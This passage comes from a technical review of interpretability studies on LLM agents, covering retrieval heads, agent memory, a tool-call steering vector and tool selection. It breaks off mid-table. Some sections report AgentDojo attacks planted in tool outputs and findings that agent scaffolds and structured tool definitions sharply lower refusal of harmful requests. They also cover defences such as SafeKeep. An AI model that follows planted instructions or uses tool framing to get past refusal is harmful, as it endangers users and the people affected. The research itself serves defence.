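The 100 heads with the highest D are called in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are called parametric heads, after the model's parameters, or weights. This procedure would produce two groups even if the heads had no natural grouping. The researchers acknowledge that some heads in between serve both purposes. They also found heads that work against an answer, which methods that discard negative shares miss.

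Ablation showed that both groups of heads affect recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's reply. In Llama 3.1, switching off 20 heads from the relevant group cut recall by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the setting, while switching off random heads made little difference. Switching off heads chosen on NQ-Swap had just as clear an effect on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by a copy-based score like Wu and colleagues'.

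The false passages also allow a sharper test, because the passage and the model's memory give different answers. The table shows recall on NQ-Swap as the team removed more heads:

| Heads removed | Answer counted | Model | None | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | True, from memory | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 24.1% | 35.1% | 16.9% |
| In-context | True, from memory | Mistral 7B | 12.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 45.9% |
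| In-context | True, from memory | Gemma 2 9B | 13.3% | 27.7% | 20.3% | 9.2% |
| Parametric | False, from the passage | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| Parametric | False, from the passage | Mistral 7B | 67.6% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 62.0% |
| Parametric | False, from the passage | Gemma 2 9B | 66.6% | 69.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

Removing some of the in-context heads made the models rely on memory more often, while removing some of the parametric heads made them follow the passage more often. But in Llama and Gemma, removing too many in-context heads eventually hurt recall from memory too. Removing them also lowered performance on closed-book prompts, which have no passage, probably because the model still has to read the question.

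### Reading the question and copying the answer

Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore looked for heads that read the question and heads that fetch the answer. For each head they calculated the relevance of every attention weight Aᵢⱼ, which links position i to an earlier token j, and added up the weights on each token:

ρⱼ = Σᵢ max(0, relevance of Aᵢⱼ to the answer)

A head's task score is the sum of ρ over the question's tokens, and its retrieval score is the sum of ρ over the answer's tokens in the passage. The task heads are the 40 heads with the highest task scores, and the retrieval heads are the 40 with the highest retrieval scores. Unlike attention share, ρ counts attention only to the extent that it contributed to the answer, so attention weight on a sink token should add little.

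In all three models, in-context heads form a band in the middle layers, with parametric heads before and after it. Task scores peak in the middle layers and retrieval scores in later ones, which suggests that the models process the question before they retrieve the answer.

To test what the groups do, the team used short biographies of 4,255 notable people. For the task heads, they gave a model a biography followed by a question such as "What was his profession?" and recorded each head's output at the last token. They call this output a function vector. They then doubled or tripled its strength and inserted it while the model read another person's biography without a question. The model usually answered the original question, using facts about the new person.

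For the parametric heads, they recorded outputs at the end of an unfinished sentence about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. With outputs from "John Backus was born in", Llama gave Helena Bonham Carter's occupation as computer scientist. For the retrieval heads, they hid a poem's title in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. Without any question about the title, the models copied it out. The table gives recall in each test, with the result for random heads in brackets:

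| Heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 94.8% (18.0%) | 88.5% (9.5%) | 88.0% (7.5%) |
| Parametric | 38.8% (6.7%) | 44.0% (13.0%) | 34.8% (6.8%) |
| Retrieval | 93.5% (15.9%) | 97.0% (8.6%) | 87.4% (3.9%) |

These effects are large, but the interventions were also strong. In the retrieval test, the team added 5 to each head's raw attention scores for the title and then multiplied them by 1,000. This overrides the query-key half of each head, so the test measures only the output-value half. The result shows that these heads copy whatever they attend to, while the evidence that the model relies on them in ordinary use comes from the ablations.

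The groups also overlap less neatly than their names suggest. Some of Gemma's task heads count as parametric heads in the first division. When the team used only task heads that were also strong in-context heads, recall for the question about birth dates dropped from 99 to 22 per cent in Gemma and from 97 to 77 per cent in Llama.

Which heads count as task heads also depends on the task. The heads found with questions did not make the models translate. A second search, using a translation instruction, found 15 other heads whose outputs made Llama translate Spanish into French almost as well as an explicit request did (31.5 against 33.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality). An agent's prompt contains role instructions, tool definitions and a call format, and still other heads may read those.

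Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the retrieval heads' outputs to detect whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Its ROC AUC was between 94 and 98 per cent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A weighted average of the heads' attention then located the right word in the passage in 84 to 97 per cent of cases. Developers could use such a probe to trace an agent's statement back to a tool's reply, though this would not establish whether the reply was trustworthy.

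### Heads that answer in other words

Agents often have to do more with a tool's reply than repeat it. For example, a weather bot might turn a temperature of 22°C into advice to leave the coat at home. A score that requires the attended token and the written token to match will miss heads that do this.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) measured the problem in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* using NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share no wording with the needle. The best head's copy-based score fell from 0.97 on the ordinary test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. In the paper's running example, the text connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer is "Yuki". A head can attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", presumably because earlier heads have already copied the name to that position.

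Their method, LOCOS, applies direct logit attribution to each source token separately. For head h, source token j and answer token y, the contribution is

φⱼ = aⱼ (uᵧ · O vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the attention weight on the token, vⱼ its value vector, O the head's output projection and uᵧ the vector the model uses to score y. Their illustration has one head that puts 30 per cent of its attention on the landmark but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", and another that puts only 8 per cent there and adds 1.3. Attention alone would pick the wrong head.

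LOCOS then compares the needle, of length n, with the rest of a context of N tokens:

score = Σ φⱼ (in the needle) − n/(N − n) × Σ φⱼ (elsewhere)

The scaling matters because the rest of the text is much longer than the needle. In another of the paper's illustrations, 12 needle tokens contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, which leaves the head with a score of about 4.5.

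The team tested the ranking on six models by replacing the chosen heads' queries with an average, so that their attention no longer depended on what the model was writing. Qwen3-8B normally scored 0.401 on NoLiMa, measured by overlap with the correct answer. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced the score to zero, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the copy-based score left it at 0.292 or 0.337, depending on which test had supplied the ranking. Recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal.

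Removing the heads LOCOS selects might hurt performance simply because they raise the answer's score, whichever part of the text they draw on. Gema and colleagues therefore also removed heads that raise the score mainly from text outside the needle. Performance hardly changed, so it matters that the contribution comes from the needle.

A second control suggests a smaller role for the output-value circuit. It kept the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but replaced φ with plain attention. Removing the top 50 heads on this measure reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, so more than half of the improvement over the copy-based score on the same test did not depend on measuring what heads write. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the top 20 heads ranked by attention alone did more damage than removing the top 20 ranked by LOCOS. LOCOS was more reliable across models, but neither ranking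 was always better.

Exactly which heads belong to the group is also uncertain. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were the same. LOCOS may also favour heads near the output because it is a form of direct logit attribution.

A translated answer also uses different words from its source, but the source is still clear. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage in one language and asked for an answer in another. They used another language model to match each word of the answer to its source, then counted how often a head attended to the matching word. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 heads for English, German or Swahili were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads. Masking 25 of the cross-language heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered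 accuracy on reasoning tests by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 for masking ordinary retrieval heads. Each test used a single language throughout, so these heads evidently do more than translate.

For an agent, φ would be more informative than attention share. Summing φ separately over external tokens and the agent's own tokens would estimate how much each kind of text directly raised the score of the agent's next word. Gema and colleagues did not try this, and it would require a known correct word at each step.

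### An agent that consults past runs

The closest test of retrieval heads in agents concerns memory. Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulator, ALFWorld, and science experiments in another, ScienceWorld. Before each task, software finds the record of a similar successful run and adds it to the prompt. The record alternates between what that agent observed, thought and did. It helps a great deal:

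| Model | Simulator | Score without a record | Score with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 45.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | ScienceWorld | 29.4 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 1.5 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ScienceWorld | 35.0 | 76.2 |

To find the heads responsible, the team collected tasks that an agent failed without the record and completed with it. A language model marked the snippet of the record that had enabled the agent to succeed. The team then ranked heads by their attention to that snippet from the last token of the prompt, just before the decisive step. They took this method, which does not require the agent to copy anything, from Zhang, Yin and colleagues' *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*.

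Masking the top ten heads in Qwen or the top five in Llama removed most of the benefit of the record, while masking the same number of random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that a few heads matter for using the record, but weaker evidence that they are specialised for it, because the experiment did not mask the same heads in agents without a record. The heads might also read the task description or the latest observation, and losing that information would make an agent fail too.

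Hong and colleagues then measured which part of the record an agent was using at each step. They averaged the attention of the top five heads over each segment and multiplied it by the length of the prompt. This score is lift without dividing by the segment's length, so a long segment can score highly just for being long. A causal test in Qwen still supported the measure, as removing the 20 per cent of segments with the highest scores clearly hurt performance, while removing the lowest 20 per cent had little effect.

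The scores also helped explain particular mistakes. In one run, the agent should have picked up a bar of soap but went to the sink instead. At that moment, its retrieval heads were attending more to a segment about going to the sink than to the one about picking up the soap.

The team then had a language model use these measurements to rewrite misleading or neglected segments. Qwen's score on ALFWorld rose from 70.9 to 81.3, and Llama's from 26.1 to 47.8. Rewriting the records without attention data raised the scores to 77.6 and 37.3. The comparison does not isolate the value of the attention data, because the simpler version also left out a second stage of analysis.

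### Warnings attached to a procedure

A stored procedure can be relevant to a task and still be wrong for it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, examined agents whose software distils past runs into short procedures and adds the closest matches to the prompt. They focused on cases where a procedure resembles the task but calls for the wrong tool. Just before the agent named a tool, they measured

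margin = highest score of a similar but wrong tool − highest score of the right tool or of making no call

With no stored procedures, the margin in Qwen3-8B was 7.31, so the model already favoured a wrong tool in these difficult cases. Adding two procedures raised it to 10.71. Lin and colleagues then added notes to each procedure that explained when it applies, what signs of risk to look for, what to avoid and how to recover from a failure. With these notes, the margin fell to 2.26, so the model still favoured wrong tools on average.

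Extra text without warnings achieved up to two-thirds of that improvement. Adding the same amount of neutral text reduced the margin to 6.60, and adding the same amount of procedure text reduced it to 5.14.

Attention provides better evidence that the model used the warnings. The ratio of average attention per token on the warnings to that on the procedure was 0.15 when the procedure suited the task, 1.23 when it did not, and 1.81 after a failed step. Blocking attention to the warnings from the position where the model chooses a tool raised the margin by 3.45. Blocking attention to the same amount of other text did not have this effect.

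The increase of 3.45 is much smaller than the 8.45 difference between the two kinds of memory. Some of the remaining effect may reach the decision indirectly, through positions that had already attended to the warnings. In Qwen3-14B, blocking the same path raised the preference for wrong tools by only 0.27. The experiment blocked a path instead of switching off particular heads, so it shows that attention to warnings matters, but not that some heads specialise in reading them.

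Lin and colleagues also ran their agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what tools return. Procedures without warnings raised the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B from 8.0 to 10.0 per cent. The complete system, which includes a loop that repairs failed steps while the agent runs, lowered it to 5.9 per cent. With the warnings in the prompt but without that loop, the rate was 10.5 per cent, so getting the model to attend to warnings about its tools evidently did not make it resist planted instructions.

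### Why "in-context" does not mean "external"

The Atlas study divides heads by where an answer comes from, whoever wrote the text they read. The weather bot shows how this division crosses the one between external and own tokens:

| | The head reads external text | The head reads the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| The context supplies the answer | Copies "22" from the tool's reply | Copies "Paris" from the bot's earlier call |
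| The weights supply the answer | Recalls that France uses Celsius on reading "Paris" in the user's request | Recalls the same fact on reading "Paris" in the bot's reasoning |

Kahardipraja and colleagues compared heads that read the context with heads that supply stored knowledge, almost entirely on text the models had not written. The passages and questions were external, and the models' replies were at most 20 tokens long. The researchers also left out the chat template, so nothing in the prompt marked whose turn it was. In an agent, their method would group heads that read tool outputs with heads that reread the model's own reasoning.

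Many parametric heads are in early layers, where the researchers suspect that they add facts about the people and places in a question before later heads read it. Parametric heads supply knowledge while the model processes external text, and in-context heads are just as active while it writes, so parametric heads are not "producers" of text.

Wu and colleagues provide some evidence about the second column from tests in which Mistral 7B solved school mathematics problems step by step. The 2025 version reports that masking 50 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 45.1 to 22.1 per cent, while masking 50 random heads lowered it to 34.4 per cent. They conclude that retrieval heads carry intermediate results from one step of reasoning to the next. However, the errors they print show the model losing prices and quantities stated in the question, which are external tokens. Masking a whole head cannot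 show which source matters, because it cuts off both the question and the reasoning. Saha Roy's method of blocking a head's attention to chosen tokens could test the two separately.

Hong and colleagues' agents would be well suited to comparing attention to stored records with attention to the current run. The records are external, but they consist of thoughts and actions in much the same form as the agent's own. The study measured attention only to the records. The same action often appears in both a record and the current run, so comparing attention to the two copies would control for wording.

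## The decision to call a tool

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* traces how Qwen3-8B decides whether to call a tool or answer directly, from the wording of the request to the first token of the response. Three of the attention heads the paper identifies attend to the scaffold, the part of the prompt that holds the role instructions, the tool definitions and the required call format.

### A difference of one word

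Experiments on a model's internals usually compare two prompts that differ in one respect, but such pairs are hard to construct when an agent's prompt runs to hundreds of tokens. The team found that in coding tasks, changing a single verb was enough to change whether the model called a tool. The model calls a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function body but replies in prose when asked to "discuss" it. The team built 500 pairs of prompts, identical except for the verb, from programming exercises in Python, Java and C++. The verbs were five for action (add, build, complete, save, write) and five for analysis (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). The team used 300 pairs to study the mechanism and held out 200 for testing.

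With Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode off, the first token shows whether the model has decided to call a tool, because a call opens with a special marker and a direct answer opens with ordinary text. The main outcome is whether the marker is the most likely first token. This measure is clear but narrow. In the coding prompts, the model has not yet written anything, so it can attend only to external tokens. The team also kept only pairs in which the verb had the intended effect.

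How often a verb in the request leads to a tool call depends on the tool. When the team replaced the file-writing tool with one for submitting reviews, the call rate rose from 4 to 100 per cent on "review" requests and fell from 100 to 34 per cent on "write" requests. The model evidently compares the request with what the tool can do.

### The tool-call vector

The team used activation patching to locate the decision. They copied the residual stream at one layer and position from an action prompt into the paired analysis prompt. Patching at the verb changed the outcome in early layers, while in later layers the change came from patching at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its first token. Patching that position at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

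The tool-call vector μ is the average difference at this point over the 300 training pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σᵢ [h(action promptᵢ) − h(analysis promptᵢ)]

where h is the residual stream entering layer 24 at the final position. Adding μ to the held-out analysis prompts raised the share that began with a call from 0 to 100 per cent. Subtracting it from the action prompts lowered the share from 100 per cent to 0. The team also compared the change in the marker's score with the natural gap between the two kinds of prompt:

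effect of adding μ = (32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

Subtracting μ gave a corresponding figure of 1.04, so the vector accounts for the whole gap. In a separate control, a random vector of the same length produced calls on 18.7 per cent of analysis prompts and preserved 97.7 per cent of calls on action prompts.

Held-out pairs still closely resemble the pairs that produced the vector. The team therefore tried the vector in quite different settings:

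| Setting | Intervention | Decisions changed | With a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, SQL and e-mail | Add μ | 100% | 0% |
| Web search, SQL and e-mail | Subtract μ | 100% | 0% |
| Requests with no action verb | Subtract μ | 93.1% | Not tested at this strength |
| τ²-Bench, where the model would have called | Subtract μ | 36.7% | 1.5% |
| τ²-Bench, where it would have replied in text | Add μ | 70.0% | 0% |

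τ²-Bench is a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which an agent works through a task over many turns. The contexts held between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. That a vector from one-word differences in coding prompts works there at all is impressive, but almost two-thirds of the calls survived its removal. The marker's score fell by 5.55 on average, so subtracting μ often weakened the preference for a call without reversing it. In the web, SQL and e-mail tests the team had rescaled the vector to suit each domain, which may partly explain the better results.

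Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a similar vector without using verb pairs. They ranked ordinary questions by how likely the model was to start a tool call, then subtracted the average activation for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked. In Qwen3-4B, adding twice this vector raised the call rate from 7 to 82 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. The vector also worked on six tools that were not used to find it, and it mostly did not change which tool the model chose.

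Chen and colleagues then set the component of the residual stream along their vector to the same value for every question, and repeated this for a series of values. Changing the value moved the call rate from 1 to 100 per cent in Gemma 4 E4B, but only from 1 to 16 per cent in Qwen3-4B. At least in Qwen3-4B, the decision therefore depends on other details of the request as well as this component.

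### Where the tendency to call comes from

The team behind the verb pairs next removed parts of the scaffold. Besides the analysis verbs they used neutral ones, such as "consider" and "handle", and measured the average probability that the model opens a call:

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool definition and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
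| Without the tool definition | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Neutral text in place of the tool definition | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Without the format template | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The model almost never opens a tool call without the format template. With the template but no tool definition, it opens a call almost regardless of the verb in the request. Adding the definition makes the decision depend on the request. Neutral text of the same length in place of the definition has part of this effect, so both the definition's content and the prompt's length matter.

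The first of these results needs careful interpretation because the template spells out the marker that the experiment counts. Without the template, a model might try to call the tool in another format, and the experiment would not count that call.

The tendency also depends on there being a task. With the full scaffold, greetings, empty messages and unrelated questions never led to a tool call. In a separate set of 300 tasks, the task text alone led to a call 32.3 per cent of the time. A neutral verb raised the rate to 86.7 per cent, an action verb raised it to 100 per cent, and analysis verbs lowered it to zero. Action verbs therefore add fairly little to an already strong tendency, while analysis verbs suppress it.

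The suppression happens mainly in layers 20 to 23, where the difference between the two kinds of prompt grows sharply along μ. MLP blocks supply 77.7 per cent of what these layers write in that direction, and attention heads 22.3 per cent. The team broke the MLP outputs down with transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP block as a sum of many features, each active on certain kinds of text. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on action prompts. One of them is associated with words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing".

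Silencing five features that suppress tool calls, out of 655,360 features in total, raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent. When five random suppressing features from the same layers were silenced instead, the rate was 2.5 per cent. The five features therefore contribute to the suppression, but most of it remained without them.

The figure of 77.7 per cent measures which components write along μ. It does not identify which heads supplied the information those components use, so it does not show that heads play a minor part. MLP blocks can use the verb and the tool definition only after heads have brought that information to the final position. The heads seem to do so early, since a linear probe could distinguish action requests from analysis requests at that position from layer 1.

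Swapping MLP outputs also shows that the MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 do not determine the decision alone. Replacing the outputs on analysis prompts with those from the paired action prompts raised the call rate from 3 to 95 per cent. The reverse swap moved action prompts about three-quarters of the way along μ towards their analysis partners, but 93 per cent of them still led to a call. The remaining quarter of the distance evidently matters, and it must come from attention heads or earlier layers.

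Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, describe a related bias in six other models, which often called a tool when they should have asked the user for missing details. They found features associated with calling and others associated with asking, and fitted

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where m is the average activation of the first set minus that of the second, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. If activation alone decided the matter, β₀ would be zero. It was positive in all six models, so they favoured calling even when the two sets were equally active. Cancelling β₀ raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 percentage points in five of the six.

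Shi and colleagues call the bias intrinsic, but a scaffold could produce the same offset. Refitting β₀ with parts of the scaffold removed would help separate the two explanations. The value of β₀ also depends on which features go into m and how strongly they normally fire, so the improvement in behaviour is better evidence than the offset.

Models that call tools needlessly do so despite having information about whether a tool is needed. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), linear probes on six models predicted whether a task required a tool before the models had generated anything, with ROC AUCs between 0.89 and 0.96. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) likewise finds that a model's actions can differ from what probes read from it.

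Developers could use such probes as an early warning. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained one probe to estimate whether an agent's next step needs a tool and another to estimate how risky the call would be. They also silenced the features the probes relied on most, but caution that this tests the probes and does not show what causes the model to act.

### Heads that attend to the scaffold

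To find out how the state at layer 24 becomes a first token, the team measured how much each head in layers 25 to 35 directly contributed to the marker's score. They picked L29H9 (head 9 of layer 29), L33H11 and L33H29 because these heads supported the marker more strongly on action prompts and shared a change in attention. The three heads attended more to the role instructions on analysis prompts and more to the format template on action prompts, although the scaffold was identical. In the head with the largest change, the template's share of attention was 72.6 percentage points higher on action prompts.

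The team then added μ at layer 24 to the analysis prompts and measured the contributions again. In a separate test they patched one head at a time from an action prompt into its analysis partner. The last column shows how often this turned a text reply into a call:

| Head | Contribution, analysis prompt | Contribution, action prompt | Contribution, analysis prompt with μ | Calls gained by patching |
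|---|---|---|---|---|
| L29H9 | 1.43 | 6.99 | 6.91 | 17.8% |
| L33H11 | 1.46 | 5.60 | 5.30 | 0.0% |
| L33H29 | 11.13 | 24.58 | 24.43 | 4.9% |

Adding μ brought the contributions of all three heads almost to their level on action prompts, although the prompt was unchanged. The heads therefore respond to a decision that is largely formed by layer 24. The reported results for this test cover the heads' contributions but not their attention, so the claim that μ also shifts their attention towards the template is an inference.

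The patching results give much weaker evidence that these heads control the decision. L29H9 has a moderate effect, L33H29 a small one and L33H11 none. Patching L33H11 slightly lowered the marker's score, by 0.39, although the head's direct contribution raises it, so something later in the network must have offset that contribution.

Other heads had larger effects. Patching L25H6 produced a call on 36.9 per cent of prompts and patching L28H3 on 32.5 per cent, even though their direct contributions hardly differed between the two kinds of prompt (by 0.06 and 0.26). These heads act through later layers, and direct logit attribution does not measure such indirect effects. They may be better candidates for a causal role than the three scaffold-reading heads, but it is not yet known what they attend to.

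MLP blocks again had the strongest effects. Patching the block in layer 34 produced a call on 49.7 per cent of prompts. In a related test, restoring a single feature of that block, one that responds to the boundaries of tool definitions, raised the call rate to 37.0 per cent.

Although patching heads one at a time can understate their combined effect, the team's searches for a small circuit responsible for the decision suggest that the computation is spread across many components. One search found 18 components whose outputs restored the full preference for a call, but random sets of 18 restored 98 per cent of it. Another method needed 100,000 connections between components to restore 81 per cent of the preference.

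The attention sink could also explain part of the change in attention, because the role instructions come at the start of the prompt, where inactive heads tend to place their attention. Heads that appear to shift attention from one part of the scaffold to another may be changing from inactive to active.

The template contains the full marker, so on action prompts the heads may just be copying it. They would then be ordinary copying heads that are useful for tool calls. Blocking only their attention to the marker, as Saha Roy did with similar diagnosis codes, would test this.

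### What recurs in other models

The team repeated the analysis in six more models, computing a new vector for each. The table gives the layer at which they intervened, counting from 0, and the results on τ²-Bench. "Suppression ratio" compares the contribution of features more active on analysis prompts with that of features more active on action prompts. "Attention shift" is the largest average increase, in percentage points, in any measured head's attention to a chosen part of the scaffold.

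| Model | Layer (of total) | Calls suppressed | Text turns turned into calls | MLP writes relative to heads | Suppression ratio | Attention shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 (36) | 61.3% | 83.0% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 (36) | 36.7% | 70.0% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 (40) | 97.0% | 73.0% | 6.9 | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 (32) | 88.4% | 7.5% | – | 1.6 | 50.3 |
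| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 (32) | 91.3% | 69.0% | – | 1.3 | 52.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 25 (40) | 75.0% | 92.0% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 40.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 35 (40) | 95.5% | 45.0% | 7.5 | 2.1 | 36.5 |

Suppression outweighs promotion in every model, and MLP blocks contribute more to the vector than attention heads do in every comparison the team made. How well the vector transfers varies a good deal. Granite's vector changed only 43 per cent of decisions in the web, SQL and e-mail tests, and adding the vector hardly ever made Qwen3.5-4B call a tool.

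The evidence for scaffold-reading heads in the other models is weaker. The attention shift describes only the most extreme head, so it cannot show that a group exists. For Mistral and Granite, the team measured attention to the tool definitions instead of the format template. In the two Qwen3.5 models, the intervention comes just before the last layer, so very few later heads can respond to it.

### Tool definitions and refusal

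A scaffold that makes a model more likely to act could also make it less likely to refuse. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 400 harmful requests and used a language model to turn each into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 per cent of the harmful requests in an ordinary chat, but only 3 per cent when the same requests came with an agent's scaffold.

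To see what had changed inside the model, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in chat. They then measured how well a request's position along this direction separated the two kinds as they added parts of the scaffold. The figures are ROC AUC:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
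| With role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool definitions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| With definitions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| With definitions in their usual format but with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Tool definitions caused the largest drop, and a chat prompt of similar length did not have the same effect. Most of the drop comes from the structured format in which developers usually write definitions. Rewriting the definitions as plain text with the same meaning undid much of it, while replacing them with nonsense in the same format undid little.

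This seems at odds with the scaffold ablation, in which the tool definition made the model less likely to call a tool. The difference may come from the requests. In the ablation, the definition reduced calls on requests for analysis, which did not suit a file-writing tool. Pan and colleagues' harmful requests came from scenarios built around the available tools, so a matching definition could make a call more likely.

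To test for a causal effect, they computed the average change in Llama's activations when the definitions went from plain text to the structured format, then subtracted it while the model responded to harmful requests. At moderate strength, refusals rose from 5.0 to 47.5 per cent and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0 to 45.0 per cent. At twice that strength, 77.5 per cent of outputs were malformed, so the method works only within a narrow range of strengths.

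Their practical remedy, SafeKeep, has the same model judge a request with the tool definitions in plain text before the agent proceeds with the usual ones. The average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models rose from 23.8 to 70.6 per cent, and the average success rate of attacks planted in tool outputs fell from 25.6 to 2.5 per cent. When the same check used structured definitions, the average refusal rate reached only 45.0 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini, however, refused more often with the structured version (66.4 against 57.4 per cent).

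All of this evidence is about representations. Pan and colleagues measured the residual stream as a whole, so their results do not show which heads carry the influence of the tool definitions to the end of the prompt.

It is also uncertain how much the refusal signal weakens and how much it only changes form. Pan and colleagues computed a new direction from Llama's agent prompts, which gave a ROC AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.740 for the direction from chat. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from using the chat direction, which fitted the agent prompts less well.

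Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from eight models in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. Refusal rates for harmful requests were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower in explicit tool use than in ordinary chat. Making tools visible while still asking for an answer in prose accounted for 23 to 62 per cent of each model's drop. A direction learned from chat still separated harmful from harmless tool prompts, with a ROC AUC between 0.758 and 0.913. But when requests registered as equally harmful, the models refused less often if they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools mainly raise the level of perceived harm at which a model refuses.

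They also tested whether chat and tool use depend on different components. In four late layers, they selected the MLP neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In all seven models suited to this analysis, silencing a setting's own neurons weakened its harm signal more than silencing the other setting's neurons did. Attention heads did not divide as clearly. In 8 of 28 comparisons, silencing the heads selected for the other setting weakened the signal more than silencing the setting's own heads, and in 6 of 28, silencing random heads weakened it more than silencing the selected ones. The test covered only those four layers, so heads that specialise in one setting could exist earlier in the network.

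## The choice among the tools described in the prompt

An agent that has decided to call a tool must still choose one of those described in its prompt. The tool-call vector in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* does not cover this choice. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) measured how much attention each tool definition receives and found that the correct tool's definition usually received the most, even when the model chose another tool. This suggests that wrong choices do not usually result from the model overlooking the correct tool in a long list.

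### The attention margin

For one layer with H heads, Chen measures the attention on a tool's definition S as

m(S) = (1 / H|Q|) Σ aₕ(q, j), over all heads h, positions q in Q and tokens j in S

Here aₕ(q, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j from position q. Q is either the last token of the prompt, where the model has yet to choose, or the tokens of the call it then writes. Chen averages m over the layers and computes

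attention margin = m(correct tool) − average m of the other tools

This measure is a difference between attention shares, averaged over every head and layer. An attention sink outside the tool definitions cannot bias it towards any tool, but a long definition has an advantage because the measure does not divide by length.

The main test used 300 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool calls, each with several tools to choose from. Chen did not let the models write their calls freely. For each tool, the experiment supplied the tool's name as the start of the answer, recorded how probable the model found it, and counted the most probable name as the model's choice. Three models made 198 wrong choices in 900 attempts. The table shows where attention from the last prompt token went in those cases:

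| Model | Wrong choices | Correct tool had the most attention | Expected by chance | Correct tool had less than the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 71% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 86% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| All | 198 | 80% | 21% | 10% |

Chen concludes that the models find the right tool but fail at the "readout", the step that turns what they have read into a tool name.

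The scoring method complicates this conclusion. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the correct tool in 92.9 per cent of the tasks, compared with 78.0 per cent under forced scoring. At least about two-thirds of the 198 failures under forced scoring would therefore not have happened in normal use. This includes more than half of the failures in which attention favoured the correct tool. Forced scoring may thus explain much of the difference between the tool that attention favoured and the tool the model chose.

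Failures may also differ in free writing. The correct tool's lead in attention at the last prompt token tended to be smaller when the model chose the wrong tool, and this margin separated right from wrong choices with a ROC AUC of 0.787. Too little attention to the correct tool's definition could still explain some real mistakes.

### Repairing the failures

Chen next tried to repair the 198 failures, using knowledge of the correct answer. Two repairs edited the prompt, by moving the correct tool's definition to the front or by repeating it. The others acted inside the model. An attention bias adds a constant δ to the scores of every token in the correct definition, in all heads and layers, before the softmax:

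new weight on token j ∝ exp(scoreⱼ + δ) if j is in the definition, exp(scoreⱼ) otherwise

A steering vector pushes the residual stream towards the correct tool, and an output bias directly raises the score of its name.

| Repair | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
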